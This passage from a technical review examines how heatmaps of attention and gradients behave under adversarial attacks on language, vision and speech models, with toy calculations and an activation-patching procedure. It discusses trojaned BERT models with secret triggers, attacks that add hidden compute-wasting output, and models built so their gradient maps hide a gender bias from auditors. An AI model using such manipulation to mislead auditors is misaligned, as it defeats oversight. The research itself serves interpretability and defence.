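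$$\text{clean: } \tfrac{15}{49}\times 0.05 = 0.015, \qquad \text{attacked: } \tfrac{7}{113}\times 0.05 = 0.003$$

These calculated values are close to the published ones, even though the imagined model attends to the correct cell equally strongly in both runs whenever it writes about that row. The 0.05 is invented, and words are not tokens, so the calculation shows only that a fall of this size can occur without a retrieval failure, not that the longer answer caused it. The same reasoning predicts a fivefold fall for the attendance figure, but the measured fall was only about threefold.

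Llama copied the rows of the Women's National Basketball League and the Big Bash League, two of the unrelated rows with the highest attention after the attack. A model normally has to attend to a row to copy it. Llama could also read the final "62" from its own copy instead of the table, which would further lower attention on the original cells.

A fairer comparison would use the same step in both answers. Both contain the words "attendance is" just before "62", so one could compare the attention at that position, counting attention to the copied row as well as the original. If the model attended to the right figure there in both runs, the attack must have caused its damage elsewhere.

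The attack is consistent with both explanations. It searches for the order of rows and columns that makes the reference answer, "State of Origin series", least likely. That order can lead the model to the wrong row, or make it start a long, clumsy procedure that it never completes.

### Attention between rows

Dong and colleagues also took a measurement that does not depend on the length of the answer. They measured how much attention the first token of each row gives to the last token of the previous row. These tokens are neighbours only because the program writes the table out as one line of text. The average rose from 0.0174 to 0.0261 after the attack, while attention within rows fell slightly, from 0.0093 to 0.0086. Dong and colleagues suggest that the new order makes the model link unrelated cells.

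However, the attack also reordered the columns, so each row now ends with an attendance figure instead of a year. That change alone may have raised attention across the boundary, in which case any harmless reordering with the same last column would raise it too.

If the prompt puts the table first and the question last, as in the printed example, Llama computes the attention between table cells before it processes the question. These values would be the same for every question about that table, including those Llama still answers correctly. They could reflect a general effect of the layout, but not a failed search for the highest attendance.

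Dong and colleagues' attention analysis has no control edit that reorders the table but leaves the answer intact, though one should have been easy to find. On the dataset that includes the sports table, Llama's answers scored 0.46 on average with the original tables, 0.41 with the rows reversed, 0.31 after a random reordering and 0.22 under the attack, so reversing the rows must have left many answers intact. Dong and colleagues also did not test whether restoring the original attention would restore the answer. "Misdirected retrieval" remains a reasonable hypothesis about one example, but the copied row is evidence against it.

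### Scattered maps and intense maps

Two studies of vision-language models, which process images together with text, found nearly opposite changes in the models' Grad-CAM maps under attack. Each study treated the change it found as a sign of how the attack works.

The attack in *XSPA* alters only the pixels along two crossing diagonal lines, about 1% of the image. It targets CLIP-type models, which classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of possible labels. On one of the four image encoders tested, accuracy on 300 photographs fell from 97% to 30%. The heatmaps' compact peaks also broke up into scattered ones. *XSPA* calls this change "consistent with the performance degradation" and concludes that the attack disrupts the visual evidence the model uses.

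The change of label could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model classifies a photograph of a bear correctly before the attack and as a boat afterwards. If the software explains the top class each time, the map after the attack shows the evidence for "boat" in a photograph without a boat. A faithful map would probably be weak and scattered, even if the model still had plenty of evidence for "bear". The paper's discussion of the heatmaps doesn't specify which class they explain.

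The study could have run a better test by comparing the heatmaps of photographs the model misclassified under attack with those of photographs it still classified correctly. At 30% accuracy, about 90 of the 300 photographs kept their correct label. If their maps scattered just as much, the scattering could not explain why the model misclassified the others. The heatmap section contains only pictures and gives no measured distance for either group.

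Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Hidden Tail*, 2025) attacked the length of a model's output instead of its content. They altered photographs so that the model answers the user's question normally and then keeps producing a special marker that the user doesn't see, which wastes the provider's computing power. On Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the average output grew from 80 tokens to 1,543, while the visible part grew from 79 to 160. Another language model rated the visible answers 4.75 out of 5, compared with 4.72 for answers about the unaltered photographs.

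Zhang and colleagues printed Grad-CAM maps for two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog tied to a fire hydrant. Without the attack, the maps were sparse, which they attributed to the model relying more on the text of the question. Under attack, the maps were more intense and spread across the whole image. They "speculate" that the attack puts the model into a state of "attentional confusion", which scatters its visual focus and allows the endless output.

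A spread-out map accompanied wrong answers in *XSPA*, but in *Hidden Tail* it accompanied visible answers that were as good as before. The models and attacks differ, so both interpretations could be right. But a spread-out map alone is not evidence that a model can no longer recognize what is in the image.

The clean and attacked maps in *Hidden Tail* may also explain different outputs. About 90% of the tokens in the average attacked output are invisible markers. If the attacked map covers all the generated tokens, it mostly shows what led the model to repeat the marker, whereas the clean map shows what led it to describe the cat. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which tokens or which layer they used. If they made separate maps for the visible answer and the tail, the first could be compared directly with the clean map.

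Their other experiments could have supplied controls. When they limited the change to an eighth of its usual strength, no output reached the maximum length. They also tested each of the attack's three goals alone, including preserving the normal answer. Photographs altered only for that goal would be close to ideal controls, because the changes would be under the same limit but wouldn't push the model toward endless output. If the heatmaps for those photographs were just as intense, the intensity would come from altering the photograph, not from the endless output.

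### A difference map for speech

The difference maps in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* show changes in raw attention, one layer at a time. The attack adds noise to a recording so that a model transcribes it wrongly. On a set of English recordings, the word error rate of Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes speech and text, rose from 3% to 97%. The paper links this increase to a shift of attention from the audio to the text.

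The heatmaps come from a single recording, with the attention averaged over all heads in a layer. The paper describes the changes as larger in the middle and upper layers and concentrated near the boundaries of the audio, at the start of the transcript, and at a few positions that already received much attention. This pattern does not show that attention shifted from audio to text. Showing that would require comparing the total attention on all audio positions in each run, which the paper does not report.

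A difference map can easily suggest such a shift because each of its rows sums to zero. Each position's attention weights sum to 1 in both runs, so any increase comes with an equal decrease. Suppose a position in the transcript gives 0.50 of its attention to the start of the text, 0.30 to the audio and 0.20 to other words in the clean run, and 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 in the attacked run. The map shows red at the start of the text and blue at the other words, but the audio's share hasn't changed. Positions at a boundary may also be attention sinks, so a red patch there need not mean that the model uses the text more.

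In one respect, subtraction works better for this attack than for most attacks on text, because the noise leaves the recording's length unchanged and each audio position has an exact counterpart. The transcript is harder to align, because a wrong transcript rarely has the same length as the correct one. A complete subtraction therefore usually requires giving both runs the same text, so in at least one run the map describes text that the model would not have written itself.

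The same study also contains evidence that the damage starts before the speech reaches the language model. The perturbation changed 99.88% of the units that represent the speech in S3Tokenizer, one of the speech encoders used to construct the attack, while ordinary noise changed 56.12%. A language model that receives almost entirely different units will probably distribute its attention differently too. The attention shift would then be a consequence of the damaged input, and restoring the old attention pattern would not recover the missing speech.

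The study used good controls for the error rates, including random noise with the same energy as the attack and the attack's own perturbation shifted in time so that it no longer matched the speech it was designed for. With HuBERT, another speech model, the word error rate was 193% under the attack, 10% with the random noise and 14% with the shifted perturbation. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.) The shifted perturbation did little harm even though it had the same strength and kind of sound as the attack. The researchers did not apply these controls to the attention maps. A difference map for the shifted perturbation would have shown how much of the attention change comes from adding any noise of that kind.

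### Interpretations that fit any change

The four comparisons measured different things and found different results, but each cites the change it found as support for its account of the attack.

| Study | Kind of map | Change under attack | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Raw attention, one table | Less attention on the correct row, more on others | The model retrieves the wrong evidence |
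| *XSPA* | Grad-CAM, a selection of photographs | Compact peaks become weak and scattered | The model loses the visual evidence |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grad-CAM, two photographs | Sparse maps become intense and widespread | The model's attention is confused |
| *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* | Raw attention, one recording | Changes near audio boundaries and the start of the transcript | The model relies less on the audio |

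It is hard to think of a change in the heatmap that would have counted against these interpretations, so the changes observed provide little support for them. A weaker map can be read as lost evidence, a stronger one as confusion, and a displaced one as distraction. Even an unchanged map could have been taken to mean that the attack works in a subtler way.

The remedy is to predict a specific change before drawing the maps. For the photographs, one could predict that when both maps explain the original label, the share of the score on the main object will fall more in successful attacks than in failed ones. The prediction would be wrong if the share fell equally in both groups. For the sports table, one could predict that an attack will reduce attention on 62,202 at the step where Llama writes the maximum, but that a harmless reordering will not.

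### A changed answer with almost the same map

An answer can also change without a large shift. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) studied software that warns when an image classifier receives unusual input. They developed a metric based on Grad-CAM to measure shifts over whole sets of images instead of single pairs. The field's existing definition of an adversarial example required only that the image keep its meaning, and they extended it to include the classifier's attention maps. They also cite an earlier observation that such heatmaps shifted consistently under attack in all the models examined.

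DeepFool, one of the attacks they describe, may not cause a noticeable shift because it looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, keeps pushing the image toward a wrong classification for a fixed number of steps, within a limit on the total change, and can end up far beyond the boundary.

A model with only two input features is enough to see the effect on the map. Let the score be $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 9.9$, where a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". The heatmap shows the product of each feature and its gradient, so it consists of $3x_1$ and $4x_2$. For a clean input of (2, 1), the score is 0.1. The smallest change that reaches a given score moves the input along the direction (3, 4), which gives these results:

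| Input | Map, feature 1 | Map, feature 2 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.00 | 4.00 | 0.10 | dog |
| Just across the boundary | 5.96 | 3.93 | −0.01 | cat |
| Far across the boundary | 4.16 | 0.74 | −5.00 | cat |

When the attack moves the score just across the boundary, both values in the map change by less than 2%, which is too little to notice in the colours, but when it moves the score far across, the second feature loses most of its score. The size of the shift depends on how far the attack moved the score, and readers can't tell that from the changed label alone because the label is the same in both cases.

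Real networks are not linear, so the gradient also changes, and even a small perturbation can alter the map more than it does here. The example is still relevant to text because many word-swapping attacks stop as soon as the label changes. If the model had low confidence in its label for the clean review, the maps before and after a successful attack may be nearly identical. They would then correctly show that the evidence has hardly changed and that the model was already close to the opposite answer.

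The size of the shift is also a poor way to rank attacks. An attack that pushes the score from 0.1 to −5 will usually change the map more than one that stops at −0.01, but both produce the same wrong label. Comparing attacks fairly requires grouping the texts by how much the target score changed, or stopping every attack at the same score.

### Detecting an attack and explaining it

The strongest results in favour of attention come from research on detection, which compares many clean and attacked cases instead of printing one pair. Some of it concerns trojaned models. An attacker has trained such a model to behave normally until a secret trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the text. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, looked for attention heads that turn to the trigger regardless of the surrounding text. They found them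 in about 94% of the trojaned models and in none of the clean ones. (The paper gives both 93.68% and 90 out of 95. The percentage corresponds to 89 out of 95, so the two differ by a single model.)

This evidence is much stronger than a printed pair of heatmaps. It covers a whole group of models, with clean ones for comparison, and the difference between the groups is far too large to be chance. It also concerns individual heads, so averaging can't hide the effect. But the attacker's training created both these heads and the response to the trigger. An ordinary adversarial perturbation exploits an untampered model, so there is no reason to expect a head that specialises in the altered word.

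Other researchers use internal signals to detect altered texts. *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (2022) identifies the attention heads that matter for a given text and uses features of that selection to detect manipulation. GPS, a detector from 2025, ranks the words by importance, masks the top ones and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. Gradient-based rankings found the altered words better than attention-based ones did.

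A signal can reliably detect an attack without contributing to how the attack works. Suppose two heads in a review classifier attend to a trigger word that changes its answer from positive to negative. Without the trigger, the score for "positive" is 1.0.

| | Attention to the trigger | Contribution per unit of attention | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.05 | −40 | −2.0 |

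With the trigger, the score is −1.0 and the model classifies the review as negative. If head A never gives more than 0.50 of its attention to any word in an ordinary review, an alarm set at that level catches every text with the trigger without false alarms. But head A has no effect on the answer. Blocking its attention to the trigger would leave the score at −1.0, while blocking head B's would return it to 1.0.

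A heatmap averaged over the two heads gives the trigger a weight of 0.475, of which 0.45 comes from head A. Readers can correctly conclude that the trigger changed the answer, but the large attention weight was not how it did so. To find out which head matters in a trojaned BERT, researchers have to block each head's attention to the trigger in turn and check whether the original answer returns.

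Detection and explanation also require different controls. A security team wants an alarm for every manipulated text, whether or not the manipulation succeeded, so a detector that flagged 90% of successful attacks and 88% of failed ones would be excellent for that purpose. It would do little to explain why the answers changed, though, because the signal is almost equally common when the answer stays the same.

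The detector may be responding only to signs of editing. Rare synonyms and misspellings can change the attention pattern by themselves. Running the detector on harmless edits with equally rare words would test this. If it flags those too, its signal reflects unusual wording, and the same signal in a heatmap has no special connection to the wrong answer.

The GPS result comes closer to an explanation, because a gradient ranking that puts the altered word near the top suggests that the output is sensitive to that word. The ranking does not identify the attention heads through which the word affected the output, or show that the attack made the model rely less on the other words.

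A detector based on attention weights can also miss an attack, because a swapped word may change the model's answer through its value vectors alone.

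## Changing the heatmap without changing the answer

An attack can change a model's answer while barely changing the heatmap. The heatmap can also change almost completely without any change in the answer, so a shift that accompanies a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the error.

### Flat outputs with steep gradients

A gradient-based map depends on the slope of the target score, and the slope can change sharply where the score itself barely moves. Suppose the score $y$ depends on a single input $x$:

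$$y = 2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The second term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 10, because the slope is $2 + 10\cos(1000x)$. At $x = 0$, the score is 0 and the slope is 12. At $x = 0.00314$, the score is 0.006 and the slope is −8. A signed map would go from strong support to strong opposition, although the output is almost the same.

A small change to the inputs can move all the colour from one to the other without changing the score. Suppose the score is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. At (1.01, 1.00), the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so $x_1$ gets all the colour. At (1.00, 1.01), the score is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1), so $x_2$ gets all the colour.

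Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, argue that deep networks contain many such transitions, so a small step in the input can easily cross one. A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the gradient is the same for every input.

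They also argue that fragility grows with the number of input dimensions. For a simple model $S = g(w \cdot x)$, the relative change in each feature's gradient is

$$\frac{w\cdot\delta\; g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

If $w$ has length 1, spread evenly over $d$ entries, and $\delta$ moves every entry by 0.01 in the worst direction, then $w\cdot\delta$ is $0.01\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.1 for 100 entries and about 2.8 for 76,800, the number of entries in 100 BERT embeddings. This model is a limited explanation because $\delta$ changes every feature's gradient by the same proportion, so the pattern of the heatmap stays the same. The same $\delta$ also changes the output the most. In deeper networks, the direction that changes the heatmap fastest can differ from the one that changes the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues compared these directions for 1,000 small photographs and report that they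 can be perpendicular.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned the idea into a bound. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient always stands at right angles to it. If $n(p)$ is the gradient's direction at a point $p$, then for two points on the surface

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

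Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the surface's sharpest curvature and $d$ is the distance along it. For $y = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the surfaces are circles, and a circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by about half a degree. Moving the same distance along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 57 degrees.

In experiments on image networks, they altered photographs almost invisibly so that each heatmap matched one from an unrelated photograph. For example, a picture of a dog got the heatmap of a picture of a cat. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods. No label changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

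The geometry applies only partly to text, because an image attack can move each pixel slightly, while a word swap replaces one embedding with another that may be far away. Researchers therefore have to measure whether text heatmaps are equally fragile.

### Word swaps that keep the label

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for synonyms that changed the explanation of a text as much as possible without changing its label. They used 500 film-review sentences from SST-2 and three transformers: DistilBERT, RoBERTa, and a BERT trained on attacked texts to make it more robust. The table gives the rank correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps before and after the swaps. The first number in each pair is for the synonyms selected by the search, and the second is for swaps chosen at random from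 those that also kept the label.

| Words changed | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53, 0.64 | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| 40–50% | 0.31, 0.47 | 0.42, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.36 |

Much of the change in the maps occurs even without an attacker. In DistilBERT, randomly swapping up to 10% of the words lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.80, and the search lowers it by only another 0.15. The brightest words are more stable than the full ranking. With the same limit on swaps, the top halves of the two maps share 77% of their words after the search and 81% after random swaps, compared with about 50% for unrelated maps.

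The output can change a lot even when the label stays the same. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", and DistilBERT's confidence in "negative" fell from 0.98 to 0.57. One more swap might have changed the label. Falling confidence can't fully explain the heatmap changes, though, because RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 after four swaps while its maps changed about as much as DistilBERT's.

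Steep gradients can't be the only cause either. LIME uses no gradients, yet its correlation for DistilBERT fell to 0.64 under the search and 0.79 under random swaps, almost the same as for Integrated Gradients. Some of this drop may be noise, since LIME relies on random samples of altered text.

Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of network, and in all of them their search disturbed the maps more than random swaps did. In a news item about an air base in Romania, a few swaps reduced the correlation between two Integrated Gradients maps to −0.07, while the probability of the correct topic, "World", fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But one of the swaps replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes who the story is about, so a different map is not obviously a fault. Ivankay and colleagues also found that a list of replacements compiled in advance could disturb the maps without access to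 the model under attack. On film reviews, the list's most common entry replaced "movie" with "cinematographic", which is rarely grammatical.

Transformer attention seemed more stable than the other explanations tested, but that stability is not a reason to trust it more. An attention sink's share of attention is also very stable, and it carries almost no information about the answer.

### Models with misleading gradients

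The swaps changed the text, but a heatmap can also be changed by modifying the model. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built models with misleading gradients, much as Pruthi and colleagues trained models to produce misleading attention. They merged a BERT classifier with a smaller network that gives every class about the same probability but has large gradients on stop words, such as "the" and "of". Like the ripple in the first example, the small network barely changes the output but greatly changes its slope.

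The merged model gave the same answer as the original for 99% of film reviews and 98% of sentence pairs in an inference task. The table shows the percentage of film reviews in which a stop word had the highest score. For the last column, Wang and colleagues first trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

| Method | Original model | Merged model | Merged, original with small gradients |
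|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × embedding | 13.9 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 12.5 | 95.5 | 96.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.7 |

Integrated Gradients resists the manipulation because it averages the slope along a path. In the one-variable example, it multiplies $x$ by the average slope between 0 and $x$, which equals the change in the output. For $x = 1$, this gives 2.008 with the ripple and 2 without it. With many inputs, the attributions must still add up to the change in the output, but they can be divided among the inputs in different ways, so some manipulation is still possible, as the last column shows.

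In another version, the small network had its large gradients on the first word of the text. An attack that replaced words in the order of their gradients needed only one replacement to change the original model's answer for 31.7% of the reviews. For the merged model, it needed two replacements for a similar share (31.4%), because it usually started with the first word, and replacing that word rarely changed the answer.

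The manipulation could also hide a bias. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which gender was strongly linked to occupation, with the task of telling surgeons from other physicians. In the original model's gradient map, pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average token. After the merger, they scored 56% below average, but they still scored well above average under Integrated Gradients.

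We cannot rule out such a model from its predictions, because they do not fully determine its gradients. If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, then $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $10x_1 - 8x_2$ all give the same predictions, but their gradients are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general version of this. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the space of possible inputs, a model's builder can freely choose the derivatives at right angles to that surface without changing any output on the data.

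Ju and colleagues reply that such constructions fool only users who treat the model as a black box, because anyone who knows its structure can find the extra part. Wang and colleagues think the extra part is hard to spot in the parameters, but they did not study concealment in depth. The danger is small for researchers who trained the model themselves but greater for auditors examining someone else's. This manipulation does not affect gradient-free methods such as LIME, though other researchers have fooled them in other ways. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several methods that are as different as possible.

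### A wrong answer with a plausible map

Attackers with access to a model can also optimise its attention patterns directly, along with its answer. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, AAAI 2026) describes A-SAGE, an attack of this kind on image transformers. It makes the model misclassify a photograph while spreading the attention and moving the heatmap off the patches that had supported the correct label. The paper reports that an ordinary attack leaves a noisy, suspicious-looking heatmap, whereas A-SAGE leaves a coherent one that seems to justify the error. In the main example, a model mistakes a cup of espresso for eggnog, and the heatmap highlights the pale froth.

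In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, images altered using one transformer, CaiT-S, also fooled another, ViT-B, in 79.4% of cases, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, in 49.7%. These rates count only wrong labels, not how often the heatmap looked convincing, and the paper reports no ratings by people. The similarity between the original and attacked heatmaps was close to zero, but a meaningless map would have given the same result, so this shows only that the maps differed.

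The examples are easy to interpret generously. When another model labelled the espresso "face powder", Zheng and colleagues considered the coffee's smooth, round surface a plausible reason. Once people know the label, they can easily find a reason like this for almost any highlighted region.

It is also unclear whether the explanation is false. If the attack made the model classify the image as eggnog because of the froth, a map that highlights the froth is correct. A faithful map should highlight whatever led to the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong, but Zheng and colleagues call this map fabricated because it supports a wrong answer. They could have tested the map by covering the froth and measuring how much the score for "eggnog" fell. If the score hardly fell, the map would be misleading.

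The result still matters for people who use heatmaps to check a model's answers. If they accept an answer because the heatmap highlights something sensible, they could accept "eggnog" too, whether or not the heatmap is faithful.

### When a changed map is correct

When an attack changes the map but not the answer, Ivankay and colleagues treat this as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful. They are assuming that if the answer stays the same, the model's processing does too, an inference that Ju and colleagues reject as a logic trap. If the processing did change, a faithful map should change with it. Ghorbani and colleagues had similarly attributed the change under their own attack to the network rather than the explanation method, because the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered input.

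Ju and colleagues tested whether the processing can change while the label stays the same. They couldn't use a heatmap because the reliability of heatmaps was the question, so they built a model in two parts. The first part reads the text and selects some of the words, about 20% for film reviews, and the second part classifies the text from those words alone. The selection is therefore an exact record of the words available to the classifier. The model reached 85.6% accuracy on SST-2.

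They then searched for synonyms that changed the selection but not the label, counting a synonym as the same word as the original. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection at all, and this rose to 50.5% with 20% changed. On MNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, the selections overlapped more, but only moderately.

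This is good evidence that the same label can be based on different words, but weaker evidence about how often that happens in an ordinary BERT. The two-part model either selects a word or leaves it out, so a tiny change can make it select a different word that is almost equally useful. The search also targeted the worst cases, with no random swaps for comparison. Because the first part processes the whole text, it could have determined the label before selecting any words, so different selections don't necessarily mean that the model reached its decision differently.

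The argument shows that a changed map isn't enough to prove the method unreliable, but it leaves open whether the method is reliable. The merged models are a clear case where it wasn't, since their gradient maps highlighted words that had little effect on the answer.

### Telling the two readings apart

The maps alone cannot decide between a fragile method and changed processing, but a crossed masking test can help. Suppose a review's map ranks "dull" highest. After a harmless swap elsewhere in the text, the map ranks "plot" highest, and the label is still negative. One removes each word from each version and measures the fall in the logit for "negative". These invented numbers show the two outcomes:

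| Word removed | Original text | Edited text, if the processing changed | Edited text, if only the map changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| "plot" | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

If the map is accurate for both versions of the text, each word matters most in the version where the map ranked it highest. If the method is wrong, "dull" remains the important word in both. The comparison needs many texts, with random words as a baseline. Sinha and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues compared the maps with each other but not with the effect of removing words, so their results are consistent with either explanation.

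The example where the score is the larger of two inputs shows a third possible outcome. For (1.01, 1.00), setting the first input to zero lowers the score by 0.01, and setting the second to zero changes nothing. After the small edit, the two inputs swap roles. The map correctly shows which input determines the score, but its colours change completely over a difference of only 0.01, because each input can almost fully replace the other. Two near-synonyms in a review can have this relationship, so it helps to remove both together as well as each one separately.

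The two-part model offers another kind of evidence because it records which words reached the classifier. A researcher could compute heatmaps for it and check whether they change when the selected words change and stay the same when they don't. If a heatmap method failed this check, it would be hard to explain the failure by hidden changes in the model. A method that passed might still fail on BERT, whose classifier isn't limited to a few words.

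### More stable maps

Several remedies aim to make heatmaps less sensitive to small changes. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a smoothed copy of the network. They replace ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the bend gentler and lowers the bound on how far the gradient can turn. On manipulated photographs, lowering $\beta$ restored the original map. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies, worked about as well but took 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. Both remained more robust than the plain methods when the attack targeted the smoothed map.

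This protection has limits for text. The experiments used image networks, and the bound covers networks built with softplus, not transformers with attention. A smoothed map also describes a slightly different model from the one that gave the answer. Averaging removes a misleading slope only if the slope cancels out across nearby inputs. It did not cancel out in the merged language models, where SmoothGrad ranked a stop word highest in 95.5% of reviews.

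Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions when testing explanation methods. This would exclude the "exasperating flick" example, which had a confidence of 0.57. They also suggest testing the methods on more robust models, such as adversarially trained ones. Sinha and colleagues' results don't support this second suggestion, because their adversarially trained BERT had the least stable Integrated Gradients maps of the three models. However, they did not report results for the same BERT without that training in the comparison, so the training may not be the cause.

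Stability is the wrong goal when the model's processing changes. A method designed to give similar texts similar maps could hide the difference that an attack study is looking for. Suppose an attack on the merged model replaces "charming" with a synonym and the answer changes from positive to negative. The gradient map would probably highlight "the" both times. A reader who took the matching maps as a sign that the model still worked the same way would miss that its answer had depended on "charming".

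## Testing whether the shift caused the changed answer

A masking test shows which words affected an answer, but not whether the attention shift made the answer wrong. To test that, researchers change the attention inside the model and leave the text unchanged. They usually use activation patching, which copies an internal quantity, such as the attention weights, from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. If the shift caused the error, copying the attention weights from the clean run into the attacked run should restore the original answer.

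### The procedure

1. Choose pairs of texts with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Fix one target score for both, such as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one.
2. Run the model on both texts and save the attention weights, value vectors and target scores. To check the software, copy the attacked run's own attention weights back into it. The score should stay the same.
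3. Run the attacked text again with the clean run's attention weights in every head and layer. The value vectors still come from the attacked text. Measure the target score.
4. Do the reverse, running the clean text with the attacked run's attention weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the value vectors, while holding the attention weights of the receiving run fixed. Otherwise, new value vectors in an early layer would also change the attention in later layers.
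6. Repeat with one layer at a time, then one head at a time, to find where the effect arises.
7. Compare the results with those for random heads and for control edits.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a version of step 5 to study heads that copy words from irrelevant text. They replaced the value at one position and kept the attention pattern fixed. The heads' output moved from the old word towards the new one, more strongly than the output of control heads did.

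Many studies copy a head's whole output instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) does this for one head at a time, at the last token of a number sequence. Copying the whole output can show whether the head matters, but not whether its attention weights or its value vectors made the difference, because the output combines both.

For step 7, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls. One patches the same number of random heads from outside the group under study. The other copies from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. The real patch has to outperform both. An attack study can also run the clean text with attention weights from a harmless edit. Almost any foreign attention pattern will change the score a little, so the attacked weights should lower it more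 than the harmless ones do.

### The restored fraction

The result of a patch is easier to compare across texts as a share of the damage it undoes:

$$R = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{attacked}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Here $y$ is the target score. An $R$ of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and an $R$ of 1 means it restored the clean score. In the invented review example, restoring the old attention weights moved the score from −0.35 to −0.10, against a clean score of 0.50, so $R$ is 0.25 / 0.85, or 29%.

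*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how models count letters. It interprets a positive value as a component supporting the correct answer, a negative value as the component suppressing that answer, and zero as no contribution. The interpretation of zero is less safe, because a second component may do the same job.

The restored fraction is unstable when the attack barely changed the score. If the score fell from 0.02 to −0.02, a meaningless change of 0.01 counts as 25% restored. Dividing the total restored amount across all texts by the total damage is therefore better than averaging the separate fractions. For control edits that hardly lower the score, the fraction isn't meaningful, so researchers should report the raw change instead. The fraction also doesn't show whether the model returned to its original answer, so that needs a separate count.

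### Necessity and sufficiency

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's effect by running the clean prompt with that component's value replaced by its value from another prompt. This test, called noising, shows whether the clean value is necessary for the model's behaviour. Denoising runs the other prompt with the component's clean value, and shows whether that value is sufficient to recover the behaviour.

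The words change places when one describes the attention shift instead of the clean attention pattern:

| Patch that changes the answer | Clean attention pattern | Attention shift |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attention into the attacked run | Sufficient for the original answer | Necessary for the error |
| Attacked attention into the clean run | Necessary for the original answer | Sufficient for the error |

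Both statements hold only for the value vectors of the run that receives the patch.

Patching in the two directions can give different results. Suppose a model answers a question correctly as long as either of two heads attends to the right cell of a table, and an attack diverts both. Restoring one head in the attacked run brings back the correct answer, but diverting one head in the clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still attends to the right cell. If the model needed both heads, the results would be reversed. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss important heads.

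### Attention knockout

A simpler intervention removes a connection without copying anything. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call it attention knockout. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, they set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity in every head of a layer:

$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

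The model adds this number to the query-key score before the softmax, so the attention weight becomes exactly zero and the other weights increase to keep the total at one.

They used it to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They took about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly and blocked the last position's attention to different parts of the sentence, across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore needed information from both the subject and the other words, at different stages.

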